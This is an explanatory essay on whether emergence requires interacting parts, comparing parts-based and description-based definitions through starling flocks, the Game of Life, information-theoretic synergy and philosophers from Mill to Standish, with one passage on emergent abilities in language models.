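# Whether Emergence Requires Interacting Parts

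## Two ways to define emergence

In science and philosophy, emergence refers to cases where a system has features that seem new compared with whatever underlies them. The usual examples include the wetness of water, traffic jams, magnetism and minds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence*, G. H. Lewes coined the term in 1875 for effects that nobody can calculate by adding up their causes. Weight is not emergent in this sense, because a thing weighs exactly what its parts weigh together. There is still no agreed definition, as the physicist McKenzie (2025) acknowledges in *Emergence*, a long survey of the subject, before offering his own. Many of the definitions fall into two families, and a flock of birds illustrates the difference.

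### One flock, two descriptions

There are two quite different ways to describe a flock of starlings turning over its roost.

The first lists where each bird is and where it is heading, and gives a rule for how each bird reacts to the ones near it. *Diffusion and Topological Neighbours in Flocks of Starlings* (Hemelrijk and Hildenbrandt, 2015) reports that, in field studies, starlings react to six or seven neighbours. Computer models suggest that flocking comes from each bird's tendency to approach its neighbours, to avoid hitting them, and possibly to line up with them.

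The second description treats the flock as a flowing body. In *Flocks, herds, and schools*, the physicists Toner and Tu replaced the individual birds with the density and average velocity of birds at every point in space. Each value is an average over a small region, which must be wider than the typical gap between birds for the average to make sense. The equations for these quantities closely resemble those for a compressible fluid. Some of their solutions have no counterpart in a single bird, such as waves of density that travel through the flock much as sound travels through air.

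Real flocks also have waves of another kind. Cavagna, Cimino and colleagues (2025), in *Spin-Waves without Spin-Waves*, filmed starlings and found that a change of direction crosses the flock as a wave that hardly weakens on the way, while the density barely changes. The speed of the wave depends on how well aligned the birds are. The measure of alignment is the polarization Φ, which for n birds all flying at the same speed v₀ is

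Φ = |v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ| / (n · v₀)

where v₁ is the velocity of the first bird, and so on. Φ is 1 when all the birds fly in parallel and close to 0 when their headings cancel out. The theory gives a wave speed proportional to 1/√(1 − Φ), in fair agreement with the field data, so a flock whose polarization rises from 0.9 to 0.975 should pass a turn along twice as fast. That is a law about flocks, with no individual bird in it. A lone bird has no turning wave, and its polarization is 1 whatever it does.

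So what makes the collective turn emergent? One answer is that many birds interact to produce it. The other is that the flock-level description has terms, such as wave speed, that the bird-level description lacks. These answers lead to two definitions:

- On a *parts-based definition*, a property is emergent when a whole consisting of interacting components has it and the components individually do not.
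- On a *description-based definition*, a phenomenon is emergent when it belongs to one description of a system and that description does not translate into another description of the same system, whether or not the system has parts.

McKenzie's definition is parts-based. Under it, shininess is emergent because a piece of gold is shiny and a gold atom is not, while mass and volume are not emergent because the whole has only the sum of what its parts have. Ryan (2007), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, instead argued that emergent properties depend on how a system's macrostate and microstate descriptions relate.

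Some authors use both definitions without choosing between them. Rizi (2026) opens *What is emergence, after all?* with wholes that have properties their parts lack, and a page later says that emergence is present when a suitable map leads from a detailed theory to a less detailed one. A flock's turning wave is emergent under both definitions, which makes flocks a popular example but a poor test of how the definitions differ.

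### Dependence and distinctness

People who hold competing definitions of emergence still agree a fair amount about what an account of it has to deliver. Sartenaer and Baysan (2021), in *Non-standard approaches to emergence*, express this agreement as two demands. The dependence demand is that an emergent thing depends on its basis for its existence, and the distinctness demand is that it is nonetheless distinct from that basis.

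The idea that emergent things are both dependent and distinct goes back to the British emergentists, philosophers who wanted a middle course between reductive physicalism and dualism. Reductive physicalists held that everything, including life and mind, reduces to physics, which is incompatible with distinctness. Dualists held that some things, above all minds, are wholly independent of physics, which is incompatible with dependence.

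The flock meets both demands. It cannot change course while every bird in it flies straight on, so the turn depends on the birds. Philosophers call this sort of dependence *supervenience*, meaning that the upper-level facts cannot differ unless the lower-level facts also differ. The pattern of turning is also distinct from these particular birds, because the same pattern could cross a flock of entirely different starlings. Sartenaer and Baysan note that the dependence might be supervenience, causation, or a relation of its own kind, and that distinctness might mean only that the two are not identical, or something stronger.

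Neither demand refers to parts. Each relates a thing to its *basis*, which need not be a collection of components. For example, the fact that a weathervane points roughly north depends on its exact bearing in degrees, because the vane cannot stop pointing roughly north unless its bearing changes. But the two facts are not the same, because the vane can swing from 3 degrees to 10 and still point roughly north. On a lenient reading, this example meets both demands without any mention of the vane's parts.

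Hardly anyone would call this emergence, so a definition has to add something to the two demands. Parts-based definitions add interacting components, while description-based definitions add a condition on how the two descriptions fit together or fail to.

In practice, accounts of emergence usually involve parts anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, which calls the two demands dependence and autonomy, gives the example of a tornado, whose behaviour depends on the dust and debris in it. It adds that almost all theorists assume that systems with emergent features consist entirely of lower-level physical entities. This assumption does not follow from the two demands as Sartenaer and Baysan word them. Some philosophers have also dropped the related idea that an emergent thing must be at a higher level than its basis. Their position is called *flat emergence*.

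### States, descriptions and coarse-graining

Defining exactly what it means for two descriptions to fit together requires a few terms. An example with four birds on a wire, each facing left or right, is enough to introduce them.

A *state* is a complete specification of a system's condition, according to some description. One state of the birds is left, left, right, left. The *state space* is the set of all states the description allows, which here has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 members. In classical mechanics, Rizi says, a system's state consists of the positions and momenta of all its particles. That state space is vastly larger, but it is defined the same way.

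Suppose someone at a distance can only count how many birds face left. This observer's description has five states, from zero to four. The list of individual headings is the *micro-description* and the count is the *macro-description*. The terms mean only "more detailed" and "less detailed", and don't imply small or large parts. The weathervane also has a micro-description (its bearing in degrees) and a macro-description (north, east, south or west), though neither divides the vane into pieces.

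*Coarse-graining* is a many-to-one map that groups detailed states into fewer, broader ones. Counting the left-facing birds, for example, sorts the sixteen arrangements into groups of one, four, six, four and one. Anyone who knows the arrangement can work out the count, but knowing that two birds face left isn't enough to tell which two.

Rizi's example is temperature, which comes from averaging the kinetic energies of many particles. For N particles, the average fluctuates by a fraction of roughly 1/√N, which is about 10 percent for a hundred particles and far too small to notice for the number in a glass of water. According to *Nonholonomic collective flows* (2026), physicists derived the closest existing continuum theory of turning flocks in the same way, by coarse-graining a model in which each bird has its own orientation and inertia.

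There are more than ten billion ways to sort sixteen states into groups, and nearly all of these coarse-grainings are useless. For this reason, Rizi's definition requires both a map and a macro-description that remains predictive after most of the detail is gone.

### Weak and strong, at one time and over time

Two further distinctions turn up all over the literature, and both are separate from the question about parts.

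A phenomenon is *weakly* emergent if someone who knew every detail of the system could in principle work out the phenomenon from those details, though perhaps only by running a simulation. It is *strongly* emergent if this is impossible even in principle.

The collective turn of a flock is a case of weak emergence. Cavagna and colleagues gave each simulated bird a rule of motion, then rotated one bird by 90 degrees. When the friction in the rule was low, the whole group turned after the first bird. When it was high, the disturbance died out. The rule also implied a certain pattern in the small, spontaneous fluctuations of a flock, but longer recordings of real starlings did not show it. The researchers then had each simulated bird respond weakly to small misalignments with its neighbours and strongly to large ones, and the simulation reproduced both the turning waves and the absence of that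 pattern. Deriving a flock's behaviour in this way therefore depends on having an accurate rule for the individual birds. Some authors define weak emergence more strictly. Mark Bedau, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reserves the term for cases where simulation is the only workable derivation.

The classic example of strong emergence is conscious experience. The philosopher C. D. Broad argued in 1925 that even a "mathematical archangel", who knew the whole structure of the physical world and could do any calculation, could not predict what it is like to see blue. Broad also thought that the behaviour of chemical compounds was irreducible, though he allowed that later science might prove him wrong. Physicists soon explained chemical bonding with quantum mechanics. Philosophers still disagree about whether strong emergence exists and how to distinguish it from weak emergence.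 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies an account of emergence as weak if it is compatible with physicalism and strong if it is not. This distinction concerns what exists, not directly what anyone could derive.

The other distinction is between emergence at one time (*synchronic*) and emergence over time (*diachronic*). Synchronic emergence is a relation between a system and its basis at the same moment. For example, a flock has a density pattern at a given instant, and no single bird has one. Diachronic emergence is the appearance of something that was not there before, as when starlings arrive at the roost in ones and twos and some minutes later form a flock that moves together. There can be synchronic emergence without diachronic emergence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines that God created the world a moment ago exactly as it now is. Everything that is synchronically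 emergent would still be there, although nothing would have emerged over time. Traditional accounts in metaphysics require the emergent thing and its basis to exist simultaneously, and Sartenaer and Baysan list diachronic accounts among the recent departures.

### The same result under both definitions

The choice of definition matters for claims about artificial intelligence, because the same result can be emergent on one definition and not on the other. Since a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, many researchers have called an ability of language models emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, discuss three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got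 80 percent. On a parts-based definition, the largest model's skill is emergent, because the network can add and no single parameter can. On a description-based definition, these scores are the wrong kind of evidence, because the definition requires two descriptions of one system and the scores give one description, the percentage of correct answers, of three systems. Krakauer and colleagues, whose own account involves both parts and descriptions, would reserve the word for a network that succeeds at a task and has also formed new coarse-grained representations inside itself. Finding those representations requires looking inside the network, because a jump in accuracy from one model to the next doesn't show that they have formed.

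## Emergence as what interacting parts produce

Parts-based definitions grew out of a question older than the word "emergence". In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), Mill asked when we can predict the joint effect of several causes from what each would do alone. In mechanics we usually can. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up exactly where it would have if the forces had acted one after the other. Mill called this principle, that the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects, the Composition of Causes. It holds even when causes cancel out. If a drain empties a reservoir as fast as a stream fills it, the water level stays the same, but the drain and the stream each still have their full effect.

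Chemical compounds have properties that are not the sum of their ingredients' properties. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and the taste of sugar of lead does not come from adding together the tastes of its ingredients. Mill thought this was even more true of living bodies, since nobody could work out from the chemistry of gelatine and fibrin that a tongue can taste. He called the laws that govern such cases *heteropathic*. He regarded them as exceptions, because every object also has some properties, such as weight, that do add up.

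Mill was writing about causes, though, and causes need not be parts of anything. In one of his examples, a certain amount of heat makes a body expand, twice as much melts it, and three times as much decomposes it. These effects differ in kind, so they can't be proportional to the heat, yet nobody would call the heat a component of the body. Lewes kept Mill's contrast when he coined the word "emergent", and he called the effects that do add up *resultants*.

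### Broad and O'Connor on wholes

C. D. Broad redefined emergence in terms of wholes and their components. In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, Broad (1925) started with an ideal he called Pure Mechanism. It has one kind of stuff, one kind of change (motion), one law for how any two particles affect each other, and one rule for combining these pairwise effects. A cloud of gravitating particles comes close to this ideal, because adding up the pulls of all the other particles on a given one gives its acceleration.

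Emergentism, in Broad's sense, is the view that some wholes don't work like this. Suppose a whole consists of components A, B and C in a particular arrangement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Broad's criterion that the whole's characteristic properties are emergent if nobody could deduce them, even in theory, from complete knowledge of A, B and C "in isolation or in other wholes". The criterion is demanding because a chemist may study A together with B, or all three in another arrangement, and use any rule of combination learned that way. A property is emergent only if the chemist still can't predict it without examining a specimen of the whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broad thought this unpredictability was a consequence of emergence, and that a property was emergent because a fundamental law, which he called *trans-ordinal*, connected it to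 the arrangement of the parts.

The philosopher Timothy O'Connor gave a more explicit definition in 1994, which Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, quotes in order to criticise it. It applies to "mereologically complex" objects, meaning objects that have parts. A property P of such an object is emergent if and only if:

- P supervenes on properties of the parts;
- none of the parts has P;
- P is not a structural property, which is one that consists in the parts having certain properties and standing in certain relations;
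- P directly influences how the parts behave.

O'Connor's definition is restricted to objects with parts before it states any conditions, so it doesn't cover objects without parts. Other definitions in the same tradition have the same restriction. Paul Teller's counts a property as emergent if nobody can explicitly define it in terms of the non-relational properties of the object's proper parts. This is much easier to satisfy than O'Connor's definition. If two coins lie three centimetres apart, no description of each coin alone would include that distance, so the distance is emergent by Teller's definition. Teller admitted that his definition covers some fairly uninteresting cases.

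### Emergence without new powers

Bedau thought that O'Connor's final condition made emergence "uncomfortably like magic", because it left unexplained how a whole could have a power over its parts that didn't come from them. He also found no active research programme that used the idea. His own definition of weak emergence requires parts but not an irreducible power. It applies to a system composed of small-scale parts, with a rule for how the parts' states change (the *microdynamic*) and large-scale states that consist wholly of the parts' states. A large-scale state is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the microdynamic and the external conditions, but only by simulation.

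His main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies unless two or three of its neighbours are alive. A pattern of five live cells called a glider reappears every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal, so we can calculate that an undisturbed glider will move 250,000 cells along the diagonal in a million steps. Another pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, scatters debris and throws off gliders. The only known way to find out whether its number of live cells will grow forever is to run the rule, which shows that growth stops after 1,103 steps.

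So the R pentomino's fate seems to be weakly emergent and the lone glider's position is not, although both are patterns of interacting cells governed by the same rule. Bedau meant this as a fact about which derivations exist, regardless of who does the deriving. A being with unlimited computing power would finish the simulation faster than anyone else but would still have to run it. Weak emergence is hard to establish in a particular case, because failing to find a shortcut doesn't show that none exists.

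The philosopher William Wimsatt approached the subject from the other side, by defining what it takes for a property to be a mere aggregate. His conditions, which he developed in the 1980s and 1990s, are roughly these:

- rearranging the parts, or swapping them for similar ones, leaves the property unchanged;
- adding or removing parts changes only how much of the property there is;
- taking the whole apart and reassembling it leaves the property unchanged;
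- the parts do not help or hinder one another in any way that affects the property.

A property that fails any of Wimsatt's four conditions is emergent to that extent. The mass of an everyday object meets all four. Volume does not, although McKenzie lists it with mass as non-emergent. Mixing 50 millilitres of water with 50 of alcohol makes only about 96 millilitres, because the two kinds of molecule pack together more closely than either does alone. Wimsatt's conditions are stricter than Mill's idea of a sum, and very few properties meet all of them.

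Scientists often cite the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay *More Is Different* in the same connection. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe, because large collections of particles behave in ways that require new concepts. He used molecules as examples. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen passes through the base and back some thirty billion times a second, so the molecule doesn't stay lopsided in either direction, which matches the underlying laws because they favour neither. A sugar molecule made by a living thing has around forty atoms and is too big to invert this way. It stays left-handed or right-handed, even though the laws for its atoms still favour neither. Physicists call this *broken symmetry*, and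 it becomes exact only in the limit of infinitely many particles. In Anderson's account, then, the number of parts matters as well as their presence.

### Two coins and one bit

Information theory can express exactly what it means for a whole to have something its parts lack. In one example, X and Y are the results of two fair coin tosses, and Z records whether they differ.

| X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|
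| heads | heads | same |
| heads | tails | different |
| tails | heads | different |
| tails | tails | same |

Before anyone looks, "same" and "different" are equally likely, so the uncertainty about Z is one bit. Seeing that X is heads doesn't help, because Y is still equally likely to be heads or tails. Seeing only Y doesn't help either. Seeing both settles the matter. If H is uncertainty and I is information, meaning the reduction in uncertainty, then

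I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

I(Y; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | Y) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

I(X, Y; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X, Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

*Partial information decomposition* splits the information that two sources, X and Y, jointly carry into four amounts: what both carry redundantly, what only X carries, what only Y carries, and what they carry only in combination, which is called *synergy*. Here the first three amounts are zero because neither coin carries any information by itself, so the whole bit is synergy.

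Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, built a definition of emergence on this idea. They consider a system of n parts whose joint state at time t is Xₜ, and a feature Vₜ of that system, such as whether two coins differ. The feature must be supervenient, which in their sense means that it adds nothing to a prediction of the future for anyone who already knows the complete state of the parts. It shows *causal emergence of order k* if

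Un⁽ᵏ⁾(Vₜ; Xₜ′ | Xₜ) > 0

where t′ is a later time and Un⁽ᵏ⁾ is the information that the feature carries about the later state and that no group of k or fewer parts carries on its own. "Causal" is a generous word here. When the data come from observation alone, the authors take it to mean only that one thing helps to predict another.

This definition applies to the coins only if there is a rule for how they change. Suppose that at the next moment the first coin shows heads if the two coins now differ and tails if they match, while the second coin lands at random. Neither coin's present face alone helps predict what comes next. But whether the coins differ predicts the first coin's next face perfectly, so this feature is causally emergent of order 1. Rosas and colleagues use the same kind of rule, for any number of coins, as a minimal example of a whole influencing one of its parts.

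They then prove that a feature can be causally emergent of order 1 only if the system has at least two parts and no single part determines the feature. They also prove that a system has an emergent feature of order k exactly when there is synergy of that order between its present parts and its future, so a researcher can rule out emergent features without first guessing what they might be.

A second example from the same paper complicates the idea that the parts must interact. A row of coins lands at random at every step, except that the number of heads has, say, a 90 percent chance of staying even if it was even and odd if it was odd. Knowing whether the present number is even or odd then gives about 0.53 bits of information about whether the next number will be even or odd. Knowing all the coins but one gives no information about this. According to Rosas and colleagues, the individual coins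 do not interact. That depends on what counts as interaction, because the rule still makes the coins depend on one another. Once all but one have landed, the last has a 90 percent chance of landing whichever way preserves the pattern. However, no coin's present state affects any particular coin's next state. The formal definition requires several parts, but it does not require them to act on one another as starlings or molecules do.

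Synergy also differs from Mill's test. Mill asked how effects combine, whereas synergy concerns what an observer can learn from each part on its own. Suppose a counter records the number of heads in two coin tosses. The uncertainty about the count is 1.5 bits, and knowing the result of either toss alone removes 0.5 bits. The tosses separately account for at most 1 bit, so at least 0.5 bits must be synergy. Yet the count is a plain sum, which Lewes would have called a resultant.

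Calculating the full decomposition soon becomes impractical, since the number of terms grows faster than exponentially with the number of parts. Rosas and colleagues therefore give a simpler test, which takes the information that the feature carries about its own future and subtracts the information that each part carries about that future. A positive result is enough to show causal emergence, but a negative one is inconclusive because the test subtracts shared information once for every part that carries it. They applied their framework to the Game of Life, simulated flocks and electrical recordings from brains. Researchers are still working on the measurements, as in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026).

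### The case for requiring parts

None of these definitions, as stated, includes an argument that emergence must involve parts. They mostly assume it. Spelled out, an argument might go like this:

1. An emergent property depends on something that produces it.
2. What produces it is a set of components acting together.
3. Describing a system in broader terms does not produce anything.
4. Someone who knows that components produce a property also knows how to investigate it.
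5. So a definition of emergence should require interacting components.

Almost everyone accepts that an emergent property depends on something. But "produces" is a stronger word than "depends on", and a whole being determined by its parts is only one form this dependence could take. *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence* (Wilson, 2024) lists several others that philosophers have proposed, including causation and the relation between a specific property and a more general one. For example, a scarlet ball is red because it is scarlet, but scarlet is not a component of red. Anyone who thinks emergence requires parts has to explain why that kind of dependence is too weak for emergence.

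The point about redescription is more persuasive. A weathervane with a bearing of 3 degrees points roughly north, and no process has to take place for the second fact to follow from the first. When a flock turns, however, the birds respond to one another, and without those responses there would be no collective turn. A definition that ignored this difference would need some other way to exclude the weathervane. But having parts does not account for the difference. Four birds on a wire are four parts, and counting how many face left only redescribes them, as rounding redescribes a bearing. If anything excludes such cases, it is the requirement that the parts interact to produce the property.

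Defining emergence by interaction also has a practical benefit, because Wimsatt's conditions are close to a list of experiments: swapping the parts, removing some, and taking the system apart and putting it back together. Cavagna and colleagues did something similar when they rotated a single simulated bird to see whether the others would follow. But interaction can be a good place to start looking for emergence without being part of its definition. Doctors who see a fever often look for an infection first, but they still call it a fever if there is no infection.

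So the argument rests mainly on the claim that only components can produce something new. The usual examples, which are compounds, flocks, grids of cells and rows of coins, can't settle this because they all have parts. They show that interacting parts can produce something new, but not whether anything else can.

### The objection that everything is emergent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, argued in his 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence* that the usual definition of emergence, arising from the interaction of parts, covers everything larger than a quark. He concluded that calling intelligence emergent yields no new predictions and explains nothing about how intelligence works. As a test, he proposed deleting the word "emergent" from the claim that intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing and seeing whether anything is lost.

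In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau makes a similar complaint about the simplest parts-based definition, which calls a property *nominally emergent* if wholes can have it and their parts cannot. His example of why this is too broad is a circle. It consists of points, and no point has a shape, so being a circle is nominally emergent. But anyone who knows that all the points are the same distance from a centre can immediately deduce that they form a circle. Bedau concludes that being a circle is a mere resultant and that a useful definition needs further conditions.

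His own extra condition passes Yudkowsky's test. Calling the R pentomino's fate "weakly emergent" means that no shortcut would have revealed it. Deleting the words would remove that claim, which someone could refute by finding a formula. O'Connor's definition also passes, since few properties, if any, have the kind of direct influence it requires. Wimsatt's conditions are more open to the charge of breadth, because nearly every property fails at least one of them and so counts as emergent. Wimsatt accepted that emergence was common. His account is still informative if a researcher reports which condition a property fails, but the word "emergent" alone tells the reader very little.

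Yudkowsky's complaint about explanation applies to every version. We cannot learn how fast a flock's turn will spread by classifying it as emergent. Working that out took a theory of how starlings respond to one another. This is a good reason not to offer emergence as an explanation, but a weaker reason to drop the category, which may still be useful for sorting phenomena. The objection also does not help decide whether parts are necessary. The extra conditions narrow down which wholes have emergent properties and have no bearing on things without parts.

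### The objection that novelty collapses into the parts

The philosopher Elanor Taylor raised a different problem in her 2015 paper *Collapsing Emergence*. Parts-based definitions contrast the properties of the whole with those of the parts, so they need a principled account of which properties belong to the parts. In *Power emergentism and the collapse problem*, Taylor illustrates the difficulty with table salt. Broad thought sodium chloride's solubility in water was emergent because nobody could deduce it from complete knowledge of sodium and chlorine in isolation. But sodium has the property of forming a water-soluble compound when it combines with chlorine. If complete knowledge of sodium includes that property, the solubility is easy to deduce and no longer counts as emergent.

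One reply is that such properties don't count. For instance, one could exclude all dispositions, which are properties that concern what a thing would do in certain circumstances. That would save the salt example. Taylor answers that similar problems arise with properties that are not dispositions, and that a rule designed to protect favourite examples makes emergence arbitrary. Drawing the line in a particular place requires an independent reason.

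Umut Baysan and Jessica Wilson proposed four in 2017. They were defending a form of strong emergence on which a higher-level feature depends on a lower-level one and has at least one power that the lower-level one lacks. In each case Taylor has an objection:

- **The parts have the new power only indirectly.** An early link in a causal chain is a less direct cause than a later one, and the parts might similarly be a mere precondition for the power. Taylor replies that time explains the difference between the links of a chain, whereas nothing comparable explains the difference between the parts and the whole.
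- **The parts have the disposition only in a lightweight sense.** Taylor agrees that sodium's disposition differs from salt's, since sodium has to combine with chlorine first. But both dispositions end with salt dissolving in water, so the parts still have a power to bring that about.
- **The new power comes from a non-physical interaction.** The parts may then have it too, but not by virtue of physical interactions alone. Taylor doubts that anyone can sort powers so cleanly. The power to dive, for instance, seems to be more than the power to fall, yet gravity is behind both. She adds that the distinction between physical and non-physical interactions would then be doing all the work.
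- **The new power belongs to a new object.** A conscious subject, for example, might be something distinct from the collection of its parts. Taylor regards this as the most extravagant option and thinks its defenders have built it around consciousness.

Taylor claims only to have made her own view look better than Baysan and Wilson's, not to have refuted them. Fritzman (2024), in *Collapsing Strong Emergence's Collapse Problem*, expects the exchange to end in a draw and offers a separate solution. The appeal to interactions looks like the most promising of the four solutions, because it doesn't depend on a list of favourite examples. Physicists could in principle discover that a system's behaviour requires an interaction beyond the known ones. Taylor's complaint that this solution depends on another distinction is not obviously damaging, since definitions often rely on distinctions from elsewhere.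 The drawback is that salt would no longer be an example of emergence, now that quantum mechanics explains chemical bonding.

Taylor's own solution is to call a property emergent if there is no available explanation of why a whole has it whenever components of certain kinds combine in a certain way. Saying that sodium has a disposition to form soluble salt doesn't supply this explanation, because it only restates the fact that needs explaining. With this definition, Taylor gives up the claim that emergence by itself marks a deep division in nature. But the definition still refers to components and the wholes they form, so the collapse problem is no argument for defining emergence without parts.

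A version of the same problem arises for weaker definitions, but there is a better answer to it. If each of the R pentomino's five cells had a disposition to belong to a pattern that stops growing after 1,103 steps, the pattern's fate would follow without any simulation. But Bedau specifies in advance what a derivation may start from, which in the Game of Life is the rule and the initial pattern. These already determine everything that happens on the grid, so there is an independent reason to exclude the extra disposition. With the coins, what counts as a property of one part is more a matter of choice. If the record for coin X includes whether it differs from coin Y, that record alone carries the full bit about Z and there is no synergy. Rosas and colleagues therefore treat emergence as always relative to a way of dividing the system into parts.

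## Emergence as a mismatch between two descriptions

Description-based definitions also began with parts. The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published an early one in 1948, in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. Emergentists had claimed that nobody could predict water's transparency from the properties of hydrogen and oxygen. Hempel and Oppenheim argued that this claim has no definite meaning until someone answers three questions.

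Whether we can work out the volume of a whole by adding up the volumes of its parts depends on what we count as a part. We can do this for a brick wall if the parts are bricks, but not if they are molecules.

If there is no limit on what we may know about the parts, nothing is ever emergent. Hempel and Oppenheim credit this point to another philosopher, Kurt Grelling, and Taylor used salt to give the same reason almost seventy years later. Hempel and Oppenheim solved the problem by listing the permitted properties of the parts in advance, leaving out any that logically imply the property being explained.

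Whether a property is emergent depends on which theory we may use to predict it. For example, a solution of sarcolactic acid rotates the plane of polarised light. A chemist can't predict this from the elements in the acid, or even from knowing that each molecule has a carbon atom holding four different atoms or groups. The chemist also needs a law that molecules with one such carbon atom rotate light. The rotation is therefore predictable if the theory contains that law and emergent if it doesn't.

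Under this definition, a characteristic W of an object is emergent relative to a theory T, a part relation Pt and a class of attributes G if W cannot be deduced from T and a description of the object's Pt-parts in terms of G.

So a property can stop being emergent without changing, because someone finds a new law. Hempel and Oppenheim welcomed this consequence. They objected to Broad's view of chemical compounds by pointing out that in 1871 Mendeleev used the pattern among the known elements to predict germanium and several of its compounds, fifteen years before anyone discovered the element. Even weight depends on a law, since we can't deduce by logic alone that a molecule weighs as much as its atoms combined, and relativity shows that the sum is slightly wrong. Weight, the standard example of a property that is not emergent, is therefore emergent relative to any theory that leaves out the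 rule for adding weights.

This definition still mentions components, but in a footnote Hempel and Oppenheim describe Paul Henle's 1942 definition, which doesn't. As they summarize it, Henle considers a phenomenon emergent if nobody could have predicted it from the theories accepted at the time and the data available beforehand. Taken literally, this would include the arrival of a comet that no astronomer had spotted.

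### Laws that do not translate

Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961) contains the best-known account of what it would take for two theories to fit together. Scientists reduce a theory, in Nagel's sense, when they derive its laws from those of a more basic one. Often the basic theory lacks some of the terms in those laws, so the derivation needs extra premises that link the two vocabularies. Philosophers call these premises *bridge laws*. For an ideal gas of N molecules with pressure p and volume V, mechanics gives

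pV = (2/3) · N · E

where E is the average kinetic energy of the molecules as they move about. There is no temperature in this equation. The bridge law E = (3/2) · k · T, where T is the temperature and k is a constant, brings it in, and the result is the ordinary gas law:

pV = N · k · T

Jerry Fodor argued in *Special Sciences* (1974) that most sciences other than physics will not get bridge laws like this one. His example was Gresham's law, which economists summarise as "bad money drives out good". People have paid each other with coins, strings of shell beads and cheques. These events have nothing interesting in common physically, so a bridge law for "monetary exchange" would have to be an enormous list of unrelated physical events. Fodor accepted that every exchange is a physical event, but he denied that physics has any laws about the listed events as a group, and concluded that the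 list could not supply a bridge law.

Jaegwon Kim's 1992 reply dealt mainly with mental states such as pain. He argued that if the items on the list are too varied for one physical law to cover them, it's unclear why a single higher-level law should cover them either. He preferred a separate reduction for each kind of case. His reply seems weaker for money than for pain, since people hoard good coins and good banknotes for much the same reasons, despite their physical differences.

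Fodor was writing about the unity of science. His argument concerns two vocabularies for the same events, and it would work equally well if a monetary exchange had no parts.

### When a model stops working

In the early 1990s Peter Cariani, who worked on artificial life (the attempt to build lifelike systems in computers, robots or chemicals), proposed defining emergence by comparing a system with somebody's model of it. Bonabeau and Dessalles (1997), in *Detection and emergence*, describe three stages. At first the model predicts the system correctly, then the system departs from the predictions, and finally someone finds a new model that works.

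The repair can take two forms. In *semantic* emergence, the modeller has to observe something new. In *syntactic* emergence, the modeller keeps the same observations but relates them in a new way. Astronomy has an example of each. Uranus strayed from its predicted path, and astronomers accounted for this by adding a previously unknown planet, Neptune. Mercury's orbit also drifted more than Newton's theory allowed, but astronomers found no new planet to explain it, and Einstein's equations accounted for the drift.

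Cariani's definition requires only a system, a model and a gap between them, not components. Its drawback is that the gap can change when the system does not. Mercury's orbit had been drifting in the same way for as long as anyone had measured it, and when Einstein published his equations, only the astronomers' model changed. It therefore seems odd to say that anything about the planet had emerged.

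### The design, observation and surprise test

A few years later, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), tried to settle by a practical test when their colleagues could use the word. Their model was the Turing test, which replaces the question of what intelligence is with the question of whether a judge can tell a machine from a person. Their own test has three conditions:

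- Design: someone has built the system by specifying local interactions between components in a language L1.
- Observation: an observer who knows the design describes the running system's overall behaviour in a language L2.
- Surprise: the two languages differ, and the observer finds it hard to see how the interactions cause the behaviour.

They applied the test to four systems, acting as the observers themselves.

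| System | Design (L1) | Observation (L2) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wasps | Each wasp places bricks according to a table of the brick patterns it might see nearby | The architecture of the nest | Emergent |
| Langton's ant | The ant moves one cell. On black it paints the cell white and turns left; on white it paints the cell black and turns right | A "highway", a repeating strip that extends indefinitely | Emergent |
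| Simulated birds | Each bird avoids crowding, matches its neighbours' heading and stays near them | A flock that parts around an obstacle and reunites | Emergent in 1987, perhaps not now |
| Robot | It avoids obstacles and seeks walls | It follows walls | Not emergent |

The robot's builder, Luc Steels, had called its wall-following emergent. By his definition, behaviour is emergent if describing it takes new categories that aren't needed to describe the components, and neither of the robot's two behaviour systems uses the category "same distance from the wall". Ronald and colleagues agreed that there were two languages, but they refused the label because the robot failed the third condition. Anyone who knows that a robot seeks walls and avoids bumping into things can easily work out that it will travel alongside the walls.

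Their remark about the birds is harder to accept. When Craig Reynolds first reported the simulation in 1987, it was a clear case of emergence. By 1999, graphics programmers were using the technique so widely that it no longer surprised people, so Ronald and colleagues suggest that it may no longer count as emergent. But neither the three rules nor the flock had changed, so if the verdict is about flocks, it should not have changed either.

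They knew that people are easily surprised, and said that what matters is how much effort it takes to get from one language to the other. They also considered having researchers write down their expectations before the experiment, a precaution that applies equally to forecasts of AI capabilities. Both refinements make the test fairer, but a phenomenon can still stop being called emergent as people get used to it. Perumalla's *Normalcy, Magic, Miracle and Error* later also tied emergence to surprise.

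### Languages without parts

Russell Standish's definition in *On Complexity and Emergence* (2001) keeps the two languages, a *microlanguage* and a *macrolanguage*, but drops the requirement of surprise. A phenomenon is emergent if the macrolanguage has basic concepts that describe it and the microlanguage does not. He points out that this definition works whether or not the observer is still surprised.

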